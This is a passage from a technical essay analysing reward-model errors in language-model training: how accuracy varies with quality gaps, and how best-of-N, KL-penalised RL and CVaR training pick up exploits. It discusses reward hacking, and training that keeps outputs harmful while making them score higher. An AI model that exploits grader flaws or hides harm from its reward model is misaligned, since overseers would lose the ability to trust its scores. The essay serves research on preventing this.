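The evidence that accuracy depends on the quality gap is much better. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta had raters say how much better one response was than the other. Its helpfulness reward model chose correctly on about 81% of pairs in which raters called one response significantly better, but on only about 55% of pairs in which they called the difference negligible or were unsure. Its safety reward model chose correctly on 94% and 55% of the corresponding pairs in the safety data.

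Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Preferences*, found the same pattern in recorded speech. They used six collections of clips with mean opinion scores, which are listeners' average ratings of sound quality. They paired the clips, trained several kinds of reward model to pick the better one in each pair, and sorted the test pairs by the difference in score. Their best reward model was right on 80% of all pairs but wrong on 40% or more of the closest ones. Every model's error rate fell markedly as the difference grew.

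Some of those errors come from noise in the listeners' ratings. If each clip's average rating has a standard error of 0.25 points, and nothing else is known about two clips whose ratings differ by 0.1, the higher-rated clip is actually the worse one about 39% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would appear to be wrong on about 39% of such pairs. But the reward models also had room to improve. When Cao and colleagues changed the training of one type to give more credit for correct choices on close pairs, its accuracy on pairs within half a point rose from 57.4% to 60.7% on one collection, with smaller gains on others.

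*WildReward* provides weaker evidence because it sorts pairs by the reward model's own score margin. Accuracy was 87% on the half with the widest margins and 77% or 78% on the full set, depending on model size, so it must have been about 67% to 70% on the other half. A small margin can mean that two responses are close in quality or that the reward model missed a large difference.

All three results show that close pairs are harder. But none of them groups pairs by overall quality as well as by gap, so they can't show whether a strong pair and a weak pair with the same gap are equally hard.

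### Where the training data runs out

Small quality gaps can't explain why accuracy on a fixed set of pairs changes with the training data. In the speech study, an older quality predictor called UTMOS ordered 87% of pairs correctly on BVCC, a collection of the kind it was built for, and the new reward model ordered 86% correctly. On the other five collections, UTMOS was 11 to 17 percentage points behind the new model, which had trained on four of those five. The new model was also a much larger network, but its size gave it no advantage on BVCC.

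Zhang and colleagues' rubrics improved most on responses like those used to refine them. Refining a rubric on one pair of great responses raised its agreement with the judge by 5.5 points on strong pairs and 0.5 on weak ones, while refining it on one pair of good responses raised agreement by 1.9 points on strong pairs and 1.7 on weak ones. The kinds of revision also differed slightly. On medical prompts, good responses more often led to penalties for obvious mistakes, and great ones more often led to splitting a complex criterion into parts. Any one of these differences could be chance, but together they fit the idea that accuracy improves in the part of the score range the new data comes from.

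Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data did not cover the top of the score range. Crowdworkers testing for harm chose the worse reply at every turn, so the data "only tells models what *not* to do", as Bai and colleagues put it. The helpfulness data had a smaller gap because crowdworkers asking for help chose the better reply. Those conversations therefore tended to improve, and the assistant's helpfulness scores stayed well inside the range covered by the comparisons.

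Bai and colleagues recommended filling the gap by having crowdworkers choose the best reply to a harmful request instead. They had noticed in early versions of the experiment that people found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, and sometimes chose the wrong one.

The same project also contains the reverse case. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons had seen few dangerous requests and few harmful replies, so they had little data at the bottom of the score range. They did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, presumably because they had learned that a good reply does what the user asks, and applied this even when the user asked for help with a crime. Training on both kinds of comparison largely fixed the problem, and larger reward models were less affected by an uneven mixture of the two.

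*WildReward* shows that a small amount of data can determine how a reward model behaves where training examples are sparse. The paper inferred the quality of each response from the user's next message. Users often complain when an assistant correctly refuses a request, so this method labeled some good refusals as bad. *WildReward* used a language model to find and correct about 572 of these labels in a dataset of 186,000 examples (roughly 0.3%). It then compared reward models trained with and without the corrections on the safety part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses.

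| Training labels | Correct when refusing is right | Correct when helping is right |
|---|---|---|
| With corrected refusals | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |

The corrections turned a reward model that missed most harms into one that raised many false alarms. These figures come from one training run of each kind, but a swing of 62 points is too large to dismiss. They also complicate the missing-data explanation, because the second reward model had examples of refusals, but the labels on them were wrong.

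### Labels that leave out the strength of a preference

Most preference data records which response won but not by how much. Bai and colleagues, for instance, dropped the weakest preferences and gave every remaining comparison equal weight. A comparison won by a slightly clearer sentence therefore counts as much in training as one won by avoiding a catastrophic error, wherever in the score range the responses fall.

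Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tried to recover the lost information using datasets in which people graded each comparison on a seven-step scale, from significantly worse to significantly better. Along with the scores, their method learns cut-off points that divide score differences into these grades. For example, a difference between two of the cut-offs means "slightly better", and a larger one means "better". Training penalises a score difference that is too large for its label as well as one that is too small, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss always falls as the chosen response's lead widens.

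They compared the method with ordinary Bradley–Terry training on the same data and language model, and tested both on the original RewardBench. For each pair ranked in the wrong order, they measured how far the worse response outscored the better one.

| Labels used in training | Pairs in the wrong order | Average margin of those errors | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 433 | 3.83 | about 20 |
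| Graded | 282 | 0.50 | about 2.5 |

The drop in average error margin from 3.83 to 0.50 is in raw score units, and the two reward models may not use the same scale. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty that stops the cut-off points from growing, which also keeps the scores small. Dividing every score from the ordinary reward model by 7.6 would lower its average error margin to 0.50 without correcting any pairs. A fairer comparison would divide each model's error margins by its typical margin on correctly ordered pairs.

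The fall in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale, and neither does a second test. For that test, the researchers took reward models trained with three older ways of using graded labels and fitted cut-offs to their scores afterwards. The new method predicted the exact grade on 30% of 448 held-out comparisons, while the best older method reached 16%, barely better than guessing among seven grades.

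The benefit varied with the underlying language model. With this training data, an older method had the best RewardBench average for two of the three models. Knowing roughly how strong a preference is seems to be enough. When the researchers shifted every training label one step up or down at random, average RewardBench accuracy stayed at about 84%, while replacing half the labels with random grades lowered it to 76%. The researchers did not report whether the errors that disappeared were among strong or weak responses, so the results support the third position only in a general way, by showing that large errors can come from information missing from the labels.

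### The middle of the range

If small quality gaps cause most errors, reward models could make more errors in the middle of the range than at either end. If quality followed a bell curve across the 7,530 items in Christian and colleagues' comparison, most items would be near the average, and two items picked at random from the top 100 would differ about thirty times as much as two from the middle 100. Gaps at the bottom would be as large as those at the top, so reward models should agree with people least in the middle. Christian and colleagues reported agreement for the two ends and for the whole list, but not for the middle.

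*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It studied votes from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. The researchers had GLM 5.2 score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored a sample of 2,765 answers without seeing GLM 5.2's scores, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full collection.

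| First judge's band | Share of all answers | Second judge chose the same band |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–3) | about 15% | 75% |
| Middle (4–6) | about 17% | 46% |
| High (7–10) | about 69% | 91% |

When the second judge moved an answer out of the middle band, it moved it up about twice as often as down.

Chance agreement is higher in the high band because it contains so many of the answers. A second judge that assigned bands at random, in the same overall proportions, would put about 70% of the first judge's high answers in the high band. After correcting for chance, the difference between the high and low bands disappears. In both, the judges' agreement covers about 70% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, compared with only 35% to 40% in the middle band.

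Even that may reflect the band borders more than the judges. An answer scored 5 leaves the middle band if the second judge differs by two points in either direction, while an answer scored 10 has to lose four points to leave the high band. The judges' scores differed by 1.2 points on average, and the same amount of disagreement moves many more answers out of the middle. Fradkin and colleagues don't report the average difference for each band.

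Their other figures also show agreement rising with the gap. When both judges gave the two answers different scores, they agreed on the better one 84% of the time, and when both put the answers in different bands, they agreed 91% of the time. People's votes showed a weaker version of this pattern. The answer with the higher score won 58% of the time, rising to 64% when the two were in different bands. Voters also care about style and length, which the judges were told to ignore. Two judges can agree because they make the same mistake, so none of these figures measures how often either judge was right.

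### Large errors on pairs that are far apart

Small quality gaps can't explain exploits. In the invented wasp-nest example, the reward model ranks a guide built around a non-existent repellent above a complete plan that is eight points better. If errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, this would happen about once in 130 million such pairs. Real reward models make comparable mistakes often enough for training to find them. Such mistakes would be more common if the errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but then the cause of those tails would explain the exploits, rather than small quality gaps.

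Missing data is a better explanation, since many exploits look nothing like the responses a reward model was trained on. But thin data only makes a score unreliable, so it could be too high or too low. Christian and colleagues found that common English words tended to score higher in all ten reward models when they asked for the best thing ever, in eight when they asked for the greatest, and in seven when they asked for the worst. They suspect that the reward models inherited this tendency from the language models they were built on. If so, unfamiliar wording may often score too low.

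Exploits still concentrate among high-scoring responses because developers select for high scores. Suppose that a reward model overrates half of all unfamiliar responses by five points and underrates the other half by five. Its average error on them is zero, but anyone who searches for high scores will keep the overrated half and discard the rest. High scores didn't cause these errors, but among the selected responses, a high score suggests that the model may have overrated the response.

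Errors in well-covered regions are harder for the third position to accommodate. RM-Bench pairs a correct response with an incorrect one and varies their style. In the easy version the correct response is the more elaborate of the two, and in the hard version the incorrect one is. *WildReward* reports results for several widely used reward models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
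| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

Changing the style may alter the quality gap a little, but the correct response should still be better. Independent noise can lower accuracy to 50% at worst, so a result of 42% means the reward model systematically rewards something other than correctness. Differences in length and formatting are common in training data, and more of the same data can even strengthen such a bias. For example, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often chose replies with broken web links, so another 10,000 of their comparisons would have trained the reward model to score such links higher.

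A defender of the third position could answer that the training data still lacks pairs in which a plain, correct response beats a polished, incorrect one. WildReward's results give this some support. The WildReward paper suggests that the model holds up better on the hard version because real users complain about long answers that are wrong, so the model can learn this preference from its training data. But on this reading any error would count as missing data, since one can always imagine comparisons that would have corrected it. To make the claim testable, a researcher would have to measure how thin the data is before looking at the errors, for instance by counting the training pairs that resemble each test response. The researcher could then check whether those counts predict the errors better than the scores do.

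## What picking the highest score does with these errors

Best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring response, so a scoring error affects the result only if it changes which response scores highest. We can therefore calculate how much each part of the score range matters without first knowing where the largest errors are.

### How much each percentile counts

Take a single prompt, and let $u$ be a response's score percentile, meaning the share of the language model's responses that score lower. A response drawn at random is equally likely to fall at any percentile. It beats the other N − 1 responses in its batch with probability $u^{N-1}$, and any of the N could be the winner, so the winner's percentile has density $N u^{N-1}$. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of responses at percentile $u$, the average true quality of what best-of-N returns is

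$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

With N = 1, every percentile has the same weight. The weight then moves quickly to the top:

| N | Picks from the bottom half | From the top tenth | From the top hundredth | From the top thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 6% | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | almost none | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | almost none | almost all | 92% | 23% |

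Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1 and, under a perfect reward model, equals a response's score percentile. One flawed model ranks the bottom half of responses in reverse order. A second is accurate except in the top 1% of scores, where every response has a quality of 0. The first puts a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order and the second only about 2%, so the second would do far better on a benchmark of random pairs. But in best-of-16 sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, the first model's errors lower average quality by less than 0.00001. With the second, average quality is 0.49 for a random response, peaks at 0.81 with nine or ten samples, and drops to 0.51 with 64 samples and 0.08 with 256.

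Gui and colleagues, whose audit of 65 combinations of reward model and task rests on this formula, also work out what one more sample is worth:

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

An extra sample matters only if it beats the current best. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the chance that the current best lies below percentile $u$ and the new sample lies above it. This chance is highest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so the effect of the tenth sample depends mostly on scores around the 90th percentile, and that of the hundredth on scores around the 99th. Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ can't change direction more often than $Q$ does. If true quality never falls as the score percentile rises, extra samples never hurt on average. If $Q$ has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first $N$ where another sample brings no gain.

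Tulu-3 8B, one of the four reward models they tested on larger pools, shows such a turn. The researchers first gave it answers to competition problems without the questions, in a format that made each answer look like a user's message. Best-of-N accuracy peaked at four samples and had fallen 6 percentage points by 256. The highest-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3 percentage points less often than the average answer. When the researchers restored the usual chat format and put a placeholder in place of the question, they found no statistically supported decline, so the unfamiliar format seems to have mattered more than the missing question.

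### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weights the score range in nearly the same way. If training fully optimises the standard objective, it multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the assigned score, and rescales the results to add up to one. Zhang and colleagues use this to calculate what errors at different heights cost. They put true quality on a scale from 0 to 1 along which the starting model's responses are evenly spread, and suppose that the reward model rearranges these values among the responses. If $g(u)$ is the true quality of a response with assigned score $u$, the trained model's average true quality is

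$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

Here $g$ replaces $Q$, and an exponential weight replaces $N u^{N-1}$. The two weights are close when $1/\beta$ equals $N$. With $\beta = 1/16$, about 80% of the weight falls on the top tenth of scores, compared with 81% for best-of-16. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so rearranging the scores doesn't change how far the model moves from its starting point.

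Zhang and colleagues compare a reward model that reverses the order of the best c% of responses ("top c% wrong") with one that reverses the order of the worst c% ("worst c% wrong"). Mistakes at the top look tolerable while the trained model stays close to its starting point, but the win rate collapses as the KL divergence grows. Mistakes at the bottom hardly matter. The researchers also calculate that a reward model can misgrade most responses and still give a nearly optimal win rate at moderate divergence if it ranks the top tenth correctly. They conclude that training needs a reward model that is accurate among high-quality responses.

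The exponential weight, however, falls on responses with high *assigned scores*, whatever their true quality. In the "worst c% wrong" case, the worst responses change places only with one another, so none of them ever gets a high score. The formula gives a very different answer if they do. These are the results for $\beta = 1/16$:

| Mistake | Average true quality after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.94 |
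| Worst tenth in reverse order | 0.94 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.92 |
| Worst hundredth given the highest scores | 0.80 |
| Worst tenth given the highest scores | 0.24 |

Reversing the ranking within the top tenth of responses does little damage because the trained model still favours responses from the best tenth. Moving only the worst hundredth above everything else does about seven times as much damage. In Zhang and colleagues' calculation, ranking the top tenth correctly is enough partly because this already requires the reward model to keep every bad response out of that tenth. Their theorem is therefore good evidence that errors at high assigned scores do the most damage, but it doesn't show that a developer can ignore errors on bad responses.

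### What the shape of the error does

How often bad responses get the highest scores depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent random error. A very high score can come from a good response with a large error or from a bad response with a slightly larger error. The high score is useful evidence of quality only if the slightly larger error is much rarer.

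The table compares three error distributions, each with a scale of 1. Half of the responses have a quality of 1 and the other half 0. The Laplace distribution's tails fall off exponentially. Student's t, here with three degrees of freedom, has heavy tails that fall off only as a power of the error.

| Score | Chance the response is good: normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
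| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost certain | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, all scores above 1 are equally strong evidence. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score mostly reflects a large error and provides almost no information about quality.

Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N follows the same three patterns when true quality has an upper limit. As N grows, average quality approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off above its starting value if they are Laplace, and eventually returns to its starting value if they are heavy-tailed. Even with normal errors, the later gains are slow. When quality is spread evenly up to its maximum, the gap between average quality and the maximum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log N}$, so halving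 the gap requires raising N to the fourth power.

Their simulations with up to 512 samples agree. True quality was spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, and the researchers set the noise so that scores correlated with quality at between 0.5 and 0.95. The quality of best-of-N picks never declined with normal or Laplace errors. With the heaviest tails (Student's t with 2.5 degrees of freedom), it declined at every correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at 12 samples and then fell by 0.50. At 0.95, it peaked at 32 samples and then fell by 0.30. A better reward model delayed the decline and made it smaller but didn't prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 samples, although the theorem guarantees an eventual decline.

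Heavy-tailed errors do not have to be common to cause this decline. If a reward model has normal errors on nearly all responses and heavy-tailed errors on a tiny random fraction, the rare errors still determine the result once N is large enough. With a smaller fraction, the decline starts at a larger N.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already found the same dividing line. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper shows that normally distributed errors weaken the link between score and goal only slightly, while power-law errors with thicker tails than the goal's make score and goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

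Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may not protect against such errors. Suppose a language model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a response that scores 10,000. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, roughly a tenth of that of best-of-2, and the other 99.9% of responses need not change. So a model can get a very high average score while staying very close to its starting point and being no better than before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the chance of a score of 10,000 to one in a thousand would require a divergence of about 50,000.

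Kwa and colleagues proved that such models exist, not that training finds them, and they thought ordinary training would more likely raise both the score and the divergence. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores of two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify and included one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail.

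Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token strings that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.2, while the Llama model's responses averaged 0.3. That string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, about the same as choosing the best of 1.7 million samples. Doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02, too little to make this kind of exploit worthwhile in training.

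These tests are moderately reassuring about two small, old reward models. They measure the tail of the scores, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the errors. A flaw affecting one response in 100,000 would probably not appear among 16,000 samples. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it can't rule out more extreme ones.

If these light-tailed errors were also independent of quality, over-optimization should not happen, yet Gao and colleagues had measured true quality falling as their reward models' scores rose. Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that errors are not independent of quality.

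How errors relate to quality can matter as much as how heavy their tail is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases without assuming that error is independent of quality. In the first, quality and error follow a joint normal distribution, and quality varies more than error. Average quality still rises without limit as the score threshold rises, although a positive correlation between quality and error slows the gain. In the second, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when quality is low. Selecting for high scores then drives quality down to its minimum, whereas independent heavy-tailed errors would only return it to the average. In that example, quality falls faster when the tail of the error is somewhat thinner, because a large error is then stronger evidence of low quality.

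### Noisy scores for bad outputs

The simplest kind of dependence is for a reward model to be noisier about some responses than about others. Suppose that good responses have an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, bad responses have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 2, both are normally distributed, and there are equally many of each. A good response outscores a bad one 81% of the time. At the top of the range the picture changes:

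| Responses scoring above | Share of good responses | Share of bad responses | Good responses among those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 76% |
| 3 | 16% | 7% | 70% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 2% |

The wider noise pushes some bad responses far down and others far up. Best-of-N discards the first group and returns the second.

Gui and colleagues prove the general result that, if errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on true quality, the average quality of the selected response approaches the quality level with the widest errors as N grows. When that level is below average, best-of-N ends up worse than choosing at random. This happens because the log probability of an extreme score $s$ contains the term $-s^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the spread, while true quality enters only through a term proportional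 to $s$. For large enough scores, the difference in spread outweighs any difference in quality.

In this example, the responses with the largest errors are at the bottom of the range when sorted by true quality but at the top when sorted by assigned score, so picking the highest score selects them. The case for the top of the range and the case for the bottom therefore describe the same errors.

In Gui and colleagues' simulations of this effect, quality again ran from −1.73 to 1.73, and the errors at one end were about seven times as wide as those at the other. When the best responses had the noisiest scores, quality was still highest at 512 samples for all six correlations. When the worst responses had the noisiest scores, quality fell in four of the six cases:

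| Correlation between score and quality | Number of samples at the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 32 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | no decline by 512 |

The quality of best-of-N's choices fell by between 0.60 and 1.94 from the peak to 512 samples. A random choice averages 0 and no response can exceed 1.73, so the largest fall must have left best-of-N below random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, which would be a respectable benchmark result, but the quality of best-of-N's choices still declined after 32 samples.

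Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reached the same conclusion by treating best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two helps exactly when pairwise accuracy, the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, is above one half. As N grows large, accuracy depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy rises and then collapses when correct answers have the higher average but incorrect ones have the wider spread. When correct answers have the lower average but the wider spread, accuracy falls at first and then recovers.

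They also estimate when the incorrect answers catch up:

$$N^\star = e^{k^2/2}, \qquad k = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

The $\mu$s are the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and the $\sigma$s are their standard deviations. For the example with averages of 2 and 0, the formula gives about 7 samples. Yano and colleagues present it as a rough guide, and here its estimate is low, because good and bad responses are equally common above a score of 4 and a batch needs about 44 responses before one is expected to score that high. To use the formula without an answer key, they fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treat the higher-scoring one as the correct answers. That assumption fails for a reward model that prefers incorrect answers on average, as some did on the programming task in Gui and colleagues' audit.

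Little is known about whether real reward models are noisier about bad outputs. Evidence that they rank bad outputs poorly doesn't settle this, because a reward model that gives every bad response nearly the same low score also ranks them poorly. Its errors there have a narrow spread, and none of those responses reaches the top. The danger for best-of-N is a wide *upward* spread, as with an answer that is false but fluent. Gui and colleagues recommend measuring this spread directly by plotting how quickly known bad responses become rarer as the score rises. They did not do this for the public pools in their audit, which contain only 32 responses per prompt.

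### Adapting selection to the tail

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes changing the selection rule from prompt to prompt. The method scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then picks a response at random with weights that depend on the scores. The weights rise exponentially with the score under an aggressive rule and linearly under a cautious one. With the scale parameter at 0.1, a typical setting, a response that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but less than twice as likely under the linear rule. The method moves between the two rules according to the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for the shape of a tail, computed from the highest-scoring responses to each prompt. It uses the more cautious rule when the estimate indicates a heavy tail.

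In the theorems about errors, "heavy tail" means that rare scores can be extremely far from true quality. Hsu and colleagues instead use it to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, and "light tail" to mean that few do. Best-of-Tails would therefore become more conservative even if a reward model gave many excellent responses near-maximum scores with hardly any error.

The researchers tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models, and up to 1,024 samples per prompt. Plain best-of-N typically improved at first and then got worse. The cautious rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule without the later decline. A test with another reward model standing in for human preferences gave a similar result. The researchers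 warn that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that their formula for turning it into a selection rule is a heuristic.

A developer can't tell from the distribution of scores alone whether the top-scoring responses are good, because the same distribution can occur with good or bad responses at the top. In Gui and colleagues' audit, the spread of the top scores predicted poorly where a limit on N would help. When a case that clearly benefited was compared with one that did not, the spread ranked the first higher only 36% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. This doesn't contradict Hsu and colleagues' results, because Gui and colleagues measured spread differently and lacked the data to run Best-of-Tails. But a developer who can label even a modest set of responses as good or bad can check the top scores more directly.

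### Errors that training ignores

The formulas for best-of-N and KL-penalised training describe the final choice or the fully trained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning reaches its result through many small updates, and some errors affect the route. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest setting, the number that controls an output's probability grows at the rate

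$$\text{probability of the output} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{the current average reward})$$

Training therefore makes an output less likely when its reward is below the average, and the average rises during training. A wrong score that is still below the starting average is usually harmless, unless the output was one of the best. In the invented wasp-nest example, the average assigned score is 6. If a language model produced all six responses equally often, training would make both the curt but workable answer (scored 2) and the dangerous advice (scored 5) less likely, even though both scores are badly wrong. It would make the exploit (scored 9.5) more likely.

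Errors on mediocre outputs can even help. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.8. The formula gives the mediocre output a push of 0.16 and the best one only 0.018, because the mediocre output is ten times as common. Shang and colleagues prove that training can get stuck on such an output for an arbitrarily long time when the best one is rare enough. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low score prevents this. By the same reasoning, a middling score for a common bad output can slow training down, even if the score is too low for that output to win in the end.

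A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to satisfy two constraints at once, where one constraint might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both led it to learn both. Half credit worked well when the constraints were about equally hard.

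Their analysis also classes errors on very improbable outputs as harmless. This seems to conflict with the evidence that training finds rare exploits, but the proof covers only a limited amount of training, which resolves most of the conflict. The probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an exploit too rare to matter in a short run can be decisive in a long one. The proofs also assume a single prompt and a much simpler model than a neural network.

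Shang and colleagues turned the analysis into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It is ordinary ranking accuracy, except that it does not count a wrong order as an error when every rejected response scores below the average of the language model's own responses. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, so at least some misrankings at low assigned scores are irrelevant to training. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to responses the language model was likely to produce did not consistently help.

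## What weighting the worst outcomes does with these errors

Best-of-N ignores every score except the highest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst given fraction of outputs, uses the other end of the range. At a 5% level, only the fifty lowest of 1,000 scores count. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train against an equivalent formula that makes the cut-off explicit:

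$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_\eta \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - R,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

The maximum occurs when $\eta$ is the score that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. An output above this threshold adds zero to the expectation, however high its score. A reward model's errors among excellent answers therefore would not change CVaR, even if it ranked its top 900 answers in reverse order or gave one of them a score of a million.

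### How errors enter the tail

CVaR averages only the scores below a threshold. If the reward model scores a harmful output above that threshold, the output is left out of the average, just as an excellent answer would be, and training on the tail does nothing to make it rarer. Even a small overrating can cause this, because the output only has to score just above the threshold to be excluded.

When a reward model mistakenly scores an acceptable output low enough to put it in the tail, that false alarm displaces a worse output, because the tail holds a fixed number of outputs. Part of the training effort then goes toward making acceptable outputs rarer.

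If a reward model swaps the scores of two bad outputs in the tail, CVaR doesn't change, because the sum of the scores is the same, but the correction to each output does. The standard training rule, which Chaudhary and colleagues describe, corrects an output in proportion to how far its score lies below the threshold. If the threshold is 2, a rude reply scores −1 and a dangerous reply scores 1.5, training corrects the rude reply six times as strongly. A reward model that gives all bad outputs nearly the same score makes a milder version of this mistake, because training then corrects a catastrophic output about as strongly as a vague answer.

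In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) describe an early version of their method that compared bad outputs only with each other. It collected low-scoring outputs, then made those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If three outputs score −9, −8 and −4, the average is −7, so training makes the −4 output more likely although it is bad. Their language model quickly learned to produce outputs that were bad but not the worst. CVaR avoids this because it compares each output with the threshold, and nothing in the tail scores above that.

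### A thousand answers, twenty of them catastrophic

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to a question about the right dose of a medicine for a child. Twenty would poison the child if followed, 60 are poor but harmless, and 920 are acceptable. The answers in these three groups have true quality scores of −100, 2 and 7, respectively.

The reward model's 50 lowest scores go to 15 of the 20 catastrophic answers, 25 poor answers and 10 false alarms. The other five catastrophic answers state the wrong dose fluently and confidently, and the model scores them highly.

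| Answers | In the true worst fifty | In the fifty lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 20 | 15 |
| Poor | 30 | 25 |
| Acceptable | 0 | 10 |
| Average true quality | −38.8 | −27.6 |

CVaR includes three-quarters of the catastrophes, which is enough to show that something is badly wrong. The five it misses account for 10.2 points of the 11.2-point gap between the two averages. The false alarms account for one point, though they carry a fifth of the weight. The figure a developer sees could be further off, because it averages the scores the reward model assigns. If the model never assigns a score below zero, the reported CVaR can't be negative.

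Best-of-N may select the same five answers that CVaR misses. If they have the top five scores, best-of-16 returns one of them 7.7% of the time and best-of-64 27% of the time. An answer picked at random is catastrophic only 2% of the time. If the five score near the 90th percentile instead, best-of-16 returns one 1.6% of the time and best-of-64 almost never does. If a developer trains on the tail and then applies best-of-N with the same reward model, the training gives no protection against the exploits that best-of-N selects.

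### Removing harm or hiding it

Training can move a harmful output out of the tail either by making it harmless or by leaving it harmful but in a form that the reward model scores higher.

Suppose training lifts every answer out of the original tail. The 25 poor answers become acceptable, and the ten false alarms stay acceptable but in wording that scores better. The result then depends on what happens to the 15 catastrophes that had low scores:

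| The 15 low-scored catastrophes | Catastrophes left | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Become acceptable | 5 | −7.2 |
| Stay catastrophic but score above the threshold | 20 | −38.8 |

The assigned scores can rise by the same amount in both cases. In the better case, most of the danger is gone despite the reward model's errors. In the worse case, true CVaR is unchanged even though 25 poor answers improved.

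Training tends to favour whichever change is easier to reach from the model's current behaviour. An answer might drop an alarming phrase but keep the wrong dose. This argument is based on how the objective works, and none of the experiments below tests whether training made harm harder for the reward model to recognise. The nearest evidence comes from high scores, where training against a weak rubric grader led the grader to give more and more credit that independent judges rejected.

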